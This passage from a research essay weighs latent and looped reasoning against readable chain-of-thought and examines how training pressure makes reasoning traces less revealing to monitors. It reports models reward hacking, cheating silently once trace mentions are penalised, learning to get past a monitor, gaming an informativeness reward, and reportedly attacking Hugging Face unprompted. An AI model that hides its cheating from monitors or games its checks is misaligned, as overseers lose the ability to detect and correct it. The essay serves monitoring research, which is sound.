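where K describes how much each step can magnify a difference. If K is 1.1, the error after six steps is about 10 times the error from one step, and after 100 steps it is hundreds of millions of times as large. If K is 0.9, the error levels off at about 5.3 times.

This argument has two weaknesses. The guarantee for text covers only errors too small to change the chosen token, and if the model writes a wrong token, the text preserves that mistake exactly. Latent errors also don't necessarily grow out of control. Wang and colleagues' feedback became unstable when they trained with at most two passes, but adding a small share of three-pass batches kept it stable for up to 1,000 passes.

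Stability could create a different problem for repair, because a model that dampens small disturbances might also dampen a small correction and return to its original mistake. Something similar happens in text, where DeepSeek-R1 sometimes went back to refusing after researchers edited its trace. But the researchers could see in the trace that the model had reversed their edit, and could edit it again.

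### Training on reasoning that nobody can write

A developer can't easily write a good latent trace for a model to imitate. The post on opaque reasoning describes several ways around this, mainly for researchers who want to control a model that may be hiding its abilities. The developer could train on answers without reasoning, but this might not affect how the model behaves when it does reason. The developer could also let the model reason in vectors and then train it on an answer from another source.

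*An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning* tested that second option on GPT-OSS-20B, treating its reasoning as though nobody could read it. The researchers paired this reasoning with answers from a weaker model, and performance fell because the answers often contradicted the plans in the reasoning. Most of the drop disappeared when they removed the contradictory pairs. But they had to read the reasoning to find those pairs, which a developer could not do if the reasoning were vectors.

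Training a model on another model's outputs can degrade its capabilities, but the damage may be easy to undo. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* tentatively attributes the loss to an unfamiliar style of reasoning, and reports that a little training in the original style, on unrelated data, recovered most of the performance. A latent reasoner could produce such data itself.

A more promising option in the post is to take the model's own answer, improve it slightly and train on the result. Backpropagation can pass through the vectors and adjust the reasoning that led to the answer, so nobody has to find the faulty step or write a new one. This would be the closest latent equivalent of repairing a trace. But Jin and colleagues' results are a reason for some caution, because Coconut's vectors were also trained through the text that followed them, and the model learned a shortcut.

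Selecting good attempts is easier than repairing bad ones. A commenter on the post suggests recording a model's vectors while it solves problems with helpful guidance in the prompt, then training it to reproduce both the vectors and the answers without the guidance. A developer could keep only the attempts with right answers, much as STaR does with text. Reinforcement learning also requires attempts at the same problem to differ. Coconut's latent steps involve no random choice, so every attempt would contain the same reasoning. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) instead treats a latent thought as a random sample. *Latent-GRPO* adapts DeepSeek's training method to latent reasoning.

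So latent reasoners can learn from their successes, but they have no equivalent of Intervention Training, which keeps the sound part of a failed attempt and trains on a short correction.

LOTUS suggests a way around the problem. It trains its vectors on written solutions, so a developer could find and correct mistakes in the text before training. This would keep much of the benefit of readable reasoning during training, but the finished model would reason in vectors, so a monitor would have no trace to read while the model runs.

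### Passing reasoning to another model

In the Intervention Training experiments, a larger model wrote better corrections than the small model could write for itself. Sharing them was simple because both models could read the same text. Vectors are harder to share. GPT-2's have 768 numbers and Llama 3.2 1B's have 2,048, so neither model could use the other's without a translator. Even models with vectors of the same size may use the numbers differently. The commenter who favours encoders, replying to the post on opaque reasoning, hopes that models trained on similar data will develop representations similar enough to translate, but the post's author is unsure.

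Copies of the same model don't have this difficulty. One copy could pass its vectors straight to another, preserving details that a written summary would lose. This gives latent reasoning an advantage but makes oversight harder. Sheffield and colleagues count the longest chain of hidden computation across all the copies, so depth grows each time one copy passes its vectors to the next. If models could also store vectors in a lasting memory, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' measure would have no upper limit.

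### Introspection as a substitute for reading

In reply to premise 4, Arike pointed to Anthropic's work on introspection. In *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, Arike also takes that work as a sign that ordinary training encourages models to examine their own vectors, even when they can read their traces.

This is weak evidence against premise 4, because a model that can sometimes report on its internal state may still be unable to find an error there, replace it, and continue successfully from the replacement. Models often struggle to diagnose their mistakes even in text, where every earlier step is visible.

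Looping may work better than introspection, because a model could improve its vectors on each run without identifying a fault. *LoopCoder-v2* describes its loops as gradual refinement of this kind, but its model performed best with only one additional loop. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite a study of Geiping's looped model that found evidence against both gradual refinement and the kind of step-by-step reasoning people write. Loops can add useful computation, but there is little evidence so far that they correct mistakes.

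A model that combines hidden and written reasoning can correct an error once the error appears in its text. If a looped model writes 45 instead of 47, it can read the 45 and fix it, no matter how many loops produced the number. It would need introspection or a good decoder only to correct errors that never appear in its text.

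## Whether the advantage makes latent architectures less likely

Premise 5 is that correcting readable reasoning brings a larger benefit than latent reasoning does, and that developers act on this difference. The benefit of correction measured so far is small, at about 3 points for Intervention Training and less than 2 for LEAF. Latent methods have mostly saved time, as LOTUS did, or training data, as the full-bandwidth transformer did. On these results alone, a developer who had to choose between the two might well choose latent reasoning for the savings. But all these results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and a company designing its largest model has other factors to consider.

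### What latent reasoning offers

Arike's case for a switch to latent reasoning, in *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, starts with bandwidth. A vector can hold more information than a token, but whether a large model would reason better with the extra capacity is conjecture. Jin and colleagues' test with random vectors showed that a model can leave that capacity unused.

Latent architectures may become more practical as AI companies shift computation toward post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text that already exists, so a transformer can process every position at once. A model that feeds a vector from each position into the next has to process them in order, which makes pre-training slower. This disadvantage mostly disappears in reinforcement learning, because both kinds of model have to write their attempts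 one token at a time. Arike estimates that AI companies once used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training, and that the announcement of xAI's Grok 4 implied roughly equal amounts for that model.

The full-bandwidth transformer gives a rough idea of how much this change matters. One of its training runs needed an average of 1.28 passes per batch instead of one. If pre-training costs 28% more and post-training costs the same, the total bill rises by about 28% under the old spending shares and by 14% under the new ones. A developer could avoid most of that increase by pre-training an ordinary transformer and adding latent steps afterwards, as Hao's team did with Coconut. However, the spending shares are Arike's interpretation of public announcements, and nobody outside the companies knows the current ones.

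Latent reasoning can also reduce the number of tokens a company has to generate. LaTER reduced it by about a third. But fewer tokens do not always mean a lower cost. A model that runs all its layers twice for each token does about twice the arithmetic per token, so it has to halve the length of its output to keep the total arithmetic the same. Running the layers twice also saves memory, because two runs through 60 layers do roughly the work of 120 layers with half the stored weights.

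Arike's most general argument is that a model with hidden computation can do everything a text-reasoning model can, and can also use long hidden chains wherever they are more efficient. The design does permit this, but it doesn't follow that training would find those more efficient chains at a price a company would pay.

### What holds developers back

The slower pre-training is the main technical argument against switching to latent architectures. The 1.28 figure suggests that the slowdown can be modest, but it comes from small models, and Arike's post points out that earlier ways around the problem had not worked at scale.

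The stock of human text also favors readable reasoning, because a model can learn from an enormous number of written explanations and proofs but has no comparable collection of useful vectors to learn from. Arike adds that a model has to produce ordinary language and code to be useful. If its internal concepts are far from language, it has to translate them, and if they are close to language, it gains less by reasoning without words.

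This seems right about where models start, but written steps may not be essential for learning to reason in vectors. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) describes a way to train a model's continuous thoughts from final answers alone. The tasks were small, and on one of them, working out whether a path connects two points in a graph, the method needed both parts of a specially designed curriculum. A curriculum for graph puzzles can't be expected to replace the written record of human reasoning, but the result suggests that the gap may narrow.

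Unstable gradients are the best-documented obstacle to latent architectures. A gradient determines how training adjusts each weight, and researchers have known since 1994 that recurrence and depth often make gradients much noisier. Arike reasoned in 2025 that if an easy solution existed, someone would have found it by then. That inference looks weaker now that Wang and colleagues have kept their feedback stable for up to 1,000 passes and OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses loops.

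Latency matters in training as well as in use, because a deeper model takes longer to process each batch of data. Arike observes that training runs rarely last more than six months. If looping doubled the time per batch, a run of that length would get through half as many batches. The company could put more text in each batch, but beyond a certain size the extra text teaches the model very little. This constrains looped models, but how much it affects the choice of design depends on how much more the deeper model learns from each batch, which is unknown for large models.

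Readable traces also have commercial value. They help with prompts and debugging, and they are part of some developers' safety products. Arike gives the example of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains models on reasoning traces. No company has published an estimate of what losing the traces would cost.

One of Arike's arguments from human thinking resembles the reader's proposal about correcting traces. Words are discrete, and a thinker may find them more reliable and easier to correct than continuous thoughts. A latent reasoner that had to learn something like words to keep its reasoning on track would gain less from giving up real words. Zou and colleagues' analysis of accumulating errors gives this argument some theoretical support, but the comparison with people adds very little. Arike also cites a study in which people with impaired inner speech seemed to think as well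 as others, but the study tested inner speech only through silent rhyming, in 11 patients.

### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, or looping, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of its development. According to *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI used looping in only part of the model, and its appeal was efficiency at a time when businesses were complaining about the cost of the best models. Hashim similarly describes it as a way to get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model.

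Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the computational depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra used recurrence. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping so that the model's reasoning would stay legible.

GPT-4 came out in 2023 and could do little in one pass, so Hashim takes the statement to mean that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so the ratio can't be converted into an exact number of operations. But if GPT-4 performs around 500 large operations per pass, as the deepest open models of 2025 did, Astra performs at most about 1,000, compared with Arike's threshold of 10,000 for neuralese. By that standard, Astra is an ordinary text-reasoning model that can do somewhat more computation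 between words.

A factor of two is still large. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth in open models had grown so slowly that doubling it through loops would equal years of ordinary growth. But Pachocki's statement gives only an upper limit, and some of any increase may come from added layers rather than loops.

Many safety researchers were alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, wrote that the news, if true, might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the move "potentially reckless" and pointed to an incident in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. Reading the models' traces was one of the few ways investigators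 could reconstruct what had happened.

Several of the experts in Kahn's report were more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself. If one leading company adopts loops, others may follow and use more of them, until the reasoning is completely opaque. Some people therefore wanted companies to rule out even small steps in this direction, because a ban on all hidden recurrence is easier to defend than a limit on how much is allowed.

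Pachocki objected that confused reporting could start a race to build models that nobody can monitor. If competitors wrongly believed that OpenAI had abandoned readable reasoning, they might feel free to do the same. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, examined the claim that Astra wrote shorter traces because of its loops. Wallstreetcn's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, the Chinese version of the article, argues that a stronger model needs to write out less reasoning because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. Two versions of GPT-5.6 show the same pattern. Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody has concluded from this that Sol is harder to interpret.

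Raschka's explanation is plausible, but it does not rule out an effect from looping. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessors, and Sheffield and colleagues think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause. Pachocki attributes the decline to other causes. OpenAI could do a lot to settle the disagreement by training two smaller models that differ only in whether they loop, matching them for accuracy, and publishing how much each writes and how easily a monitor can catch it misbehaving.

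The case is mixed evidence for premise 5. The combined benefits of readable reasoning did not stop OpenAI from hiding a little more of the computation, though they may have helped stop it from hiding a lot more. But the reason the company gave was monitoring. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published a few days after the report, calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment carries over to new situations. The essay never mentions correcting traces to make models more capable. So Astra is evidence that a safety benefit can influence a design, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the performance benefit does.

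### A few loops, many loops and no text

A looped model such as Astra still writes a trace that a model or a developer can correct. The ability to correct text is therefore a reason to avoid hidden depth only if that depth takes much of the reasoning out of the trace.

The running totals show the difference clearly. For the sum 34 − 58 + 71 + 16, the faulty trace was 34, −24, 45, 61. Suppose one pass through the layers is enough to look up one number and add it.

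A model that loops twice per token can handle two numbers before it writes, so its trace might be just −24 and 61. A reader can confirm that −24 is right and 61 is wrong, so the mistake must be in one of the last two additions. The shorter trace doesn't show which one, but the model can still fix the mistake by going back to −24 and redoing both.

A model that loops many times per token could do the whole sum before writing anything, so its trace might contain only "61". If that answer is wrong, the model can start over, but the trace has no correct steps to keep. For this problem, the model loses the advantage of readable reasoning as completely as a model with no text at all.

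The table makes the same comparison for the hypothetical 94-layer model from earlier, using Sheffield and colleagues' measure of opaque serial depth. One ordinary pass has a depth of 7,708. The calculation assumes that every layer loops.

| Design | Longest hidden chain | What remains to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Two loops per token | 15,416 | Most written steps, with slightly larger gaps between them |
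| 100 loops per token | 770,800 | Anything from a full trace to only the answer |
| 1,000 latent steps and no text | 7,708,000 | Only the answer |

The two-loop model stays below the ceiling of 17,000 for open models that reason in text. The ability to correct text is a very weak argument against this design, and may even be an argument for it. A model with more depth per token might be better at spotting its own mistakes, because it can do more computation on each step as it reads. In *LoopCoder-v2*, looping and written reasoning reinforced each other, which gives this some indirect support.

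If a model reasons without any text, the argument applies in full, because the developer loses Intervention Training and similar methods unless latent reasoners gain an equivalent. The commenter on Arike's post had this choice in mind.

The 100-loop model is the hard case because its architecture does not determine how much it writes. A developer could train it to write every step and use the loops to check each one first. The trace would be as correctable as before, though much unwritten reasoning could go on behind it. But if the developer prioritizes speed or rewards short answers, training will favor doing more in the loops and writing less. The advantage would then shrink gradually as the number of loops rose, without the developer having to decide to give up readable text.

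A developer with a two-loop model could also reach this point without a new design, since some looped models can run for longer if a setting is changed. For now, performance may discourage developers from adding loops more than any concern about readability does. *LoopCoder-v2* did best with one extra loop, so its developers had no reason to add dozens. If later models keep improving with more loops, performance will no longer discourage developers from adding them.

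Full-bandwidth transformers are hard to place on this scale because a vector accompanies each word they write. If someone changes 45 to 47 in the written reasoning, the vector may still carry information about the 45. The model might learn to rely on the word over the vector, but a developer would have to test this before depending on edits.

### What developers have said they will not do

If correcting text made models much better, companies would keep the text without any agreement among them, because each would lose performance by dropping it. But a company that gives up performance to keep a readable trace for safety takes the loss alone while everyone shares the benefit, so the choice is easier if its competitors promise to do the same. Public commitments therefore matter more if the performance advantage turns out to be weak.

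The best-known joint statement is a 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, whose authors include Pachocki and other researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its recommendations did not bind the companies. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), one recommendation was that developers evaluate how well people can monitor their models and report the results. In the European Union, a code of practice now turns this into a report to the EU's AI Office. A company can still release a model after reporting that it is hard to monitor.

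OpenAI has been more specific about training than about architecture. Pachocki writes that the company has tried to follow a rule against supervising the reasoning process, so that models have no direct incentive to hide their intentions in it. A company could follow that rule and still build a model that reasons in vectors. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI also commits not to accept further losses in monitoring beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment generalizes. This commitment comes closer to restricting latent reasoning, because a fully latent model would presumably exceed the limit, but OpenAI has not said where the limit is.

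None of these commitments would prevent a company from adding loops. Pachocki has promised more details about Astra's architecture and called for safety standards that outside auditors or governments could enforce. Sheffield and colleagues propose that companies start by disclosing opaque serial depth. Anyone with a model's design, training plan and intended use can calculate it before training begins, so a company could apply a limit before it has spent money on training and gained a strong incentive to release the model.

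A depth limit would distinguish the two-loop model from the 100-loop model even if both wrote the same number of words. It would not catch a model whose written reasoning had turned into gibberish during reinforcement learning, because the measure deliberately ignores ordinary post-training. It can also penalize harmless designs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high because it performs long chains of operations that each need very little compute, which Sheffield and colleagues regard as a flaw in their definition. But they find the greater depth per layer in Kimi-K3, another open model, somewhat concerning.

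### Forecasts

Users of Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, have bet on several versions of this question. The most direct is *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese" instead of human language* ("SotA" means state of the art). In February 2026, bettors put the chance of this happening by the end of 2030 at 70%. Millions of people must use the model for it to count, and the main test is whether people are unable to follow its thinking. An ordinary transformer that wrote in an incomprehensible private language could therefore count.

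Another question, Manifold's *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?*, stood at 47% in December 2025. Fabien Roger, who wrote the question, defines early transformative AI as the first publicly announced system that speeds up progress in AI capabilities 30-fold. In *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*, Roger explains that plans to monitor AI thoughts are much more likely to succeed if the answer is yes. For a "yes", the system must do at least a million serial operations per answer, with no hidden chain longer than 100,000 operations. A "no" could therefore also mean that the system reasons only briefly.

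*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* also cites the market *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, which was at 91% in November 2025. This is weak evidence about readable reasoning, since a looped transformer is arguably still a transformer. Arike thought it slightly more likely that developers would stay with transformers than either this market or Roger's implied, but had no firm view about which design would win in the end.

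All three prices predate the reports about Astra. The first two markets also use different criteria to separate reasoning in text from neuralese. Arike counts 470 large operations per pass for a 94-layer model, so such a model could loop 212 times per token and still qualify as using text in Roger's market. The same model could count as thinking in neuralese in the other market if it wrote so little that people could not follow its reasoning.

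## How training on reasoning text affects what a monitor can learn from it

Readable traces that developers keep for performance help monitoring only if they still reveal what the model is doing (premise 6). The obvious threat to this premise is that repairing traces makes them a training target. Training then favours reasoning text that earns reward, and text that reveals misbehaviour may not earn it.

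### Why a penalty can remove the mention and leave the behaviour

Suppose a model has to write a program that passes some tests, and it sometimes cheats by writing code that works only for those tests. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. The developer gives 1 point for passing and takes away half a point if the trace openly discusses cheating. DeepSeek's formula would then give these advantages to a group of eight attempts:

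| Attempts | What happened | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Failed the tests | 0 | −1.44 |
| 3 | Cheated and discussed it | 0.5 | −0.16 |
| 1 | Cheated without discussing it | 1 | +1.12 |
| 2 | Solved the problem | 1 | +1.12 |

Training reinforces the silent cheat exactly as much as the real solutions. Without the penalty, the six passing attempts would each have an advantage of +0.58, and training would not favour silent cheating over open cheating. The penalty does the most harm on problems the model cannot solve, because silent cheating is then the only way to get full reward.

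If nobody grades the reasoning trace, training never penalizes a model for what it writes there, so OpenAI expects the trace to stay informative.

In work published in March 2025, OpenAI tested how much reading the trace helps a monitor and what happens when training penalizes the trace. While training what was then its most advanced model, OpenAI gave it partly written code repositories and required it to make all the tests pass. The model found two ways to cheat that worked in nearly every training environment. According to *CoT Monitoring*, GPT-4o was much better at detecting the cheating when it could read the trace than when it saw only actions and outputs. But when OpenAI trained a model against such a monitor, the model could learn to misbehave in ways the monitor no longer detected from the trace. OpenAI therefore proposed that developers penalize only outputs, using graders that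 cannot see the trace.

### Google's accidental penalty

Google published a similar result in October 2026. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. They give it as an example of why Google does not penalize the content of a model's reasoning.

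The run was small and not part of any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures from Google's safety report. During training, solution features that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

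These percentages measure different things, but together they give a rough estimate of what a monitor would lose. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, of which about 89 appeared in the trace and 11 did not. If the 26% rise means there were 126 hacks at the end, about 80 appeared in the trace and 46 did not. Hacks missing from the trace would have about quadrupled, while those mentioned in it fell by only a tenth. Much of the 61% fall in hacking-related words would then have come from traces that still mentioned the hack but discussed it less. A monitor that relied entirely on these mentions could catch at most 64% of the hacks, down from 89%.

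Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the trace. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so ordinary reinforcement learning probably did not cause the fall in the earlier run. This compares only two runs, but it agrees with OpenAI's earlier result.

### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

Language-model graders at OpenAI and Anthropic have also seen traces by mistake. They scored each attempt as a whole, so the trace could have influenced the score even though nobody had set out to penalize particular reasoning.

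Anthropic accidentally trained against the chain of thought in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, points out that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on monitoring reasoning traces. Redwood therefore did not treat the mistakes as typical of Anthropic's safety work. It also praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI later built a system to detect this kind of training, scanned its past runs and found that it had made the same mistake.

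OpenAI investigated whether the mistake had damaged its models and asked Redwood for comments on a draft. Redwood published its assessment as *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI's evidence came from three kinds of test:

- It compared graders that could see the trace with graders that could not, and found no easily measured effect on their scores.
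- It tracked a general monitorability score through the affected training, and the score stayed fairly constant. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found no effect on the score. It did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- It ran experiments with deliberate pressure on traces, for example to make them sound more confident. Various amounts of training failed to change the targeted properties, and all but one of the experiments involved more affected attempts than any released model had.

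The reviewer at Redwood mostly agreed that the training had done little harm, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those, and the grader lowered the score each time, only 15 attempts in every million would be affected. That is too few to change the average scores, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal.

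Whether so little pressure could have this effect depends on the size of the whole training run, which OpenAI keeps confidential. Redwood guesses it might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case the 15 attempts in a million would contain about 150 million. (The review puts the affected share ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) OpenAI's experiments with confidence don't answer this question, because training may change some properties of a trace much faster than others.

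Redwood puts the chance that the models learned to suppress signs of dangerous goals at perhaps 3%. If they did, a monitor would probably still catch a harmful action, since the model would need to plan it in the trace. But developers would lose an early warning that the model had a bad goal. A monitorability score based on particular tasks could stay constant even as that warning disappeared.

### Pressure that reaches the trace indirectly

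Keeping the reasoning trace away from the grader removes only the direct training pressure on it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways in which training on outputs alone can still make traces less revealing. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start writing safe-looking reasoning too. Second, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking answer more likely, because each token depends on the text before it, so rewarding the answer also reinforces the reasoning that led to it.

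Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, found that traces could become misleading even when the reward checked only whether the model had completed its task. They trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models in three settings with known loopholes:

- In a Python task, the model saw two of the three tests for each program and earned full reward for passing those two.
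- In a mathematics task, any negative number counted as correct.
- In a translation task, the model rewrote a mathematical statement in the proof-checking language Lean and earned reward if Lean accepted the result as valid code, even if it was trivial and had nothing to do with the original.

When the models were trained with only the task reward, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply in mathematics and Lean. The models wrote what looked like real reasoning, including correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that used the loophole. Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor made this worse. In the Python task, the model cheated less for about 400 training steps, then went back to cheating once it had learned to get past the monitor.

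The *KL penalty*, a common training safeguard, may have a similar effect. It discourages a model from moving far from the word probabilities it started with. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, told open models about loopholes in a coding task and asked them not to use them. The models learned to exploit the loopholes anyway during reinforcement learning. When they cheated, a model trained without the KL penalty had faithful traces, but one trained with it did not. This may be because the original model would rarely have written openly about cheating after being told not to, so the penalty discouraged such text. With only one run of each kind, the difference could also be due to chance.

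Ordinary reinforcement learning can also make traces more informative. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tracked monitorability while models trained on problems with checkable answers. It found that early gains depended strongly on the training data, with diverse problems and practice at following instructions both important. Very hard problems produced almost no gain, and allowing longer responses during training could reduce the gain even when performance improved. Because ordinary training can raise or lower monitorability, a fair test of trace editing would compare it with ordinary training on the same problems.

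### Four kinds of edit

When a developer edits reasoning traces to make a model more capable, how training on them shapes the model's reasoning text depends on what the edits change. These invented examples show four possibilities.

| Kind of edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes a wrong inference | −24 + 71 is 45. | −24 + 71 is 47. |
| Shortens | 34, then −24, then 47. Let me check that. Yes. Adding 16 gives 63. | −24, then 63. |
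| Changes tone | This test is pointless. I'll try the parser again. | Next, I will revise the parser. |
| Removes an admission | The real fix is too hard, so I'll return what the test expects. | I'll return the expected value. |

**Fixing a wrong inference** is least like Google's penalty. Intervention Training keeps a correction if the model can reach the right answer from it, regardless of whether the trace reveals anything embarrassing. The correction is also short, so most of the text stays as the model wrote it.

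However, the rule is only as reliable as the answer check. In the mathematics task with the loophole, a replacement step that led to a negative number would count as a repair. Training on that step would teach the model to cheat, although a monitor might still detect the cheating if the step gave the reason for choosing a negative number.

A commenter on Redwood's review suggested that fine-tuning on traces could also teach a model, more generally, to make its reasoning look presentable, even if the traces came from a model that was easy to monitor. The commenter was unsure how much this matters, but guessed that it matters little if the fine-tuning comes before reinforcement learning and does not cause broader misalignment. Intervention Training uses that order, but Yang and colleagues judged the method by its accuracy, so its effect on monitoring remains an open question.

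**Shortening** the trace is a greater risk. The commenter on Arike's post proposed shortening directly by asking how a model could have reached a right answer faster. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the source of the score OpenAI used in its investigation, reports that longer traces are typically easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) also lists compressing the trace as one way a model can become harder to monitor.

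Shortening a model's reasoning can remove an admission even if nobody penalizes the admission itself. A remark such as "the real fix is too hard" explains why the model is about to cheat, but the model may not need it to produce the code. An editor looking for words to cut could remove it along with repeated checks and filler. A plan the model needs to cheat successfully is more likely to remain, because the attempt would fail without it. Shortening therefore probably removes evidence of motive before evidence of a complicated action, though this is a prediction and not a measured result.

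A shortening edit would also hide more if it dropped steps rather than filler. Du and colleagues found very few steps that clearly changed a model's chance of reaching its answer. An editor that used this measure to choose cuts could therefore remove nearly everything, including calculations a reader needs to follow the argument.

**Changing tone** may often be harmless. DeepSeek's readable training examples for R1 presumably helped human monitors more than they hurt them. But changing tone could also remove useful information. A model's complaint that a test is pointless could be an early sign that it is about to skip the test. Tone also includes expressions of doubt, which von Recum and colleagues found useful for recovering from errors. A monitor could use them to find the steps the model was least sure of.

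OpenAI's experiments on confidence suggest that a modest amount of reinforcement learning does not easily change a trace's tone. Fine-tuning on rewritten text changes tone much more directly, so that result offers little reassurance about editing the tone of training text. It is unknown to what extent a model trained to sound more polite or professional would also leave out admissions.

**Removing an admission** applies the same kind of pressure as Google's penalty, and the evidence that it harms monitoring is the strongest of the four. A developer who wanted only better performance would have no reason to ask for it, but another model told to improve the traces may remove an admission because it reads like a flaw.

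A developer could try to avoid this by throwing away whole attempts that contain cheating. That works only if the decision to discard an attempt does not depend on its trace. With the proportions at the start of Google's run, a filter that read the traces would remove about 89 of every 100 hacks. The remaining 11 would all be silent, so the model would train on examples of cheating without mentioning it. A test the model has not seen, like the third one in the Python task, can identify cheating from the code, so a filter based on it can remove both silent and open cases.

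One edit can do several of these things. Rewriting a faulty step might also shorten it and smooth its tone, which is a good reason to keep corrections as small as possible. It also matters whether a model writes the corrections. Pachocki and colleagues linked model-generated data to an increase in controllability, and that increase could happen even if every edit fixed a real error.

### Rewarding traces that predict the output

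Anwar and colleagues propose adding a reward for traces that are informative about what the model goes on to do. They measure this with *mutual information*, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be the prompt, Z the trace, O the output and Y the property that a monitor looks for, such as whether the code cheats. If δ is the gain in accuracy that an ideal monitor gets from reading the trace as well as the prompt, then

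δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X)),

where I(Y; Z | X) is the information that the trace adds about the property once the prompt is known. If that information is 0.02, the trace can improve the monitor's accuracy by at most 20 percentage points.

A developer usually doesn't have a label for every kind of misbehaviour, so the method rewards information about the whole output instead. The two quantities are related by

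I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

The last term is everything the trace reveals about the output apart from the property of interest. From a trace that discusses variable names at length, a reader might learn a lot about the program but nothing about whether it cheats. Rewarding the total therefore doesn't guarantee better monitoring.

To calculate the reward, the researchers ask how likely the model was to give its output after its own trace, compared with the average over all the traces in the group:

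reward = log(probability after its own trace / average probability over the group's traces).

Suppose a group has four attempts. One attempt's output has a probability of 80% after its own trace, and 10%, 20% and 10% after the other three. The average of the four is 30%, so the reward is log(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98. If the output were equally likely after every trace, the reward would be log(1) = 0. The real method uses groups of 16, adjusts for the length of the output and caps the reward.

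This should discourage silent cheating. If the trace reads like an honest solution but the output cheats, the trace does little to help predict the output, so the attempt scores lower. The silent cheat in the earlier table would no longer score as well as the real solutions.

The researchers tested this in the same three settings while the model was also under pressure to satisfy the monitor. The model gradually stopped cheating in the Python task, never cheated in mathematics, and cheated less often in Lean but did not stop. The monitor's accuracy stayed high in all three, though the result was less clear in Lean.

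They also had a language model score the final traces from 0 to 4 on Emmons and colleagues' scales. The table shows the scores for coverage, which measures how much of the reasoning needed for the answer is in the trace.

| Reward | Python | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and satisfying the monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Both, plus informative traces | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

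Legibility was at least 3.9 in all nine cases, so the traces stayed almost perfectly readable even when they lost monitorability by leaving out most of what produced the answer. High coverage didn't ensure monitorability either. In mathematics, pressure from the monitor raised coverage by more than a point, but the monitor became worse at spotting cheating.

### Gaming the reward

A model could try to earn this reward by copying its answer into the trace. Anwar and colleagues found no sign of this in their main experiments, but those models had no information about how the reward worked. The researchers therefore trained GPT-OSS-120B on graduate-level science questions with two prompts that explained the reward. In one, they told the model that the grader favored predictable answers. In the other, they described how the reward was calculated and how to exploit it.

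Deliberate gaming rose from 0.1% of attempts to about 1%, as judged by another language model. The share of traces with at least two copies of the answer rose much more, from 3.8% to 55.1% with the simpler prompt and 26.0% with the detailed one. The researchers see no meaningful difference in the average information score, although it was 26% higher with the simpler prompt than with the ordinary one. The reward for copying is limited because a trace gets no reward if the answer is just as predictable from the other traces in the group.

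In the same experiment, the new reward may have reduced accuracy. With the ordinary prompt, the model trained with the new reward scored 81.6%, while the one trained only on the task scored 91.4%. But the models with the new reward and the special prompts scored 91.3% and 90.0%, so the low score may be specific to that one run.

### Restoring a trace after other training

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, published on 3 December 2026, Bakker and Anwar applied the reward in a separate stage after other training. They started with three models whose traces had become harder to monitor. One had learned to compress its trace, another had been trained against a monitor, and the third had been fine-tuned on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three.

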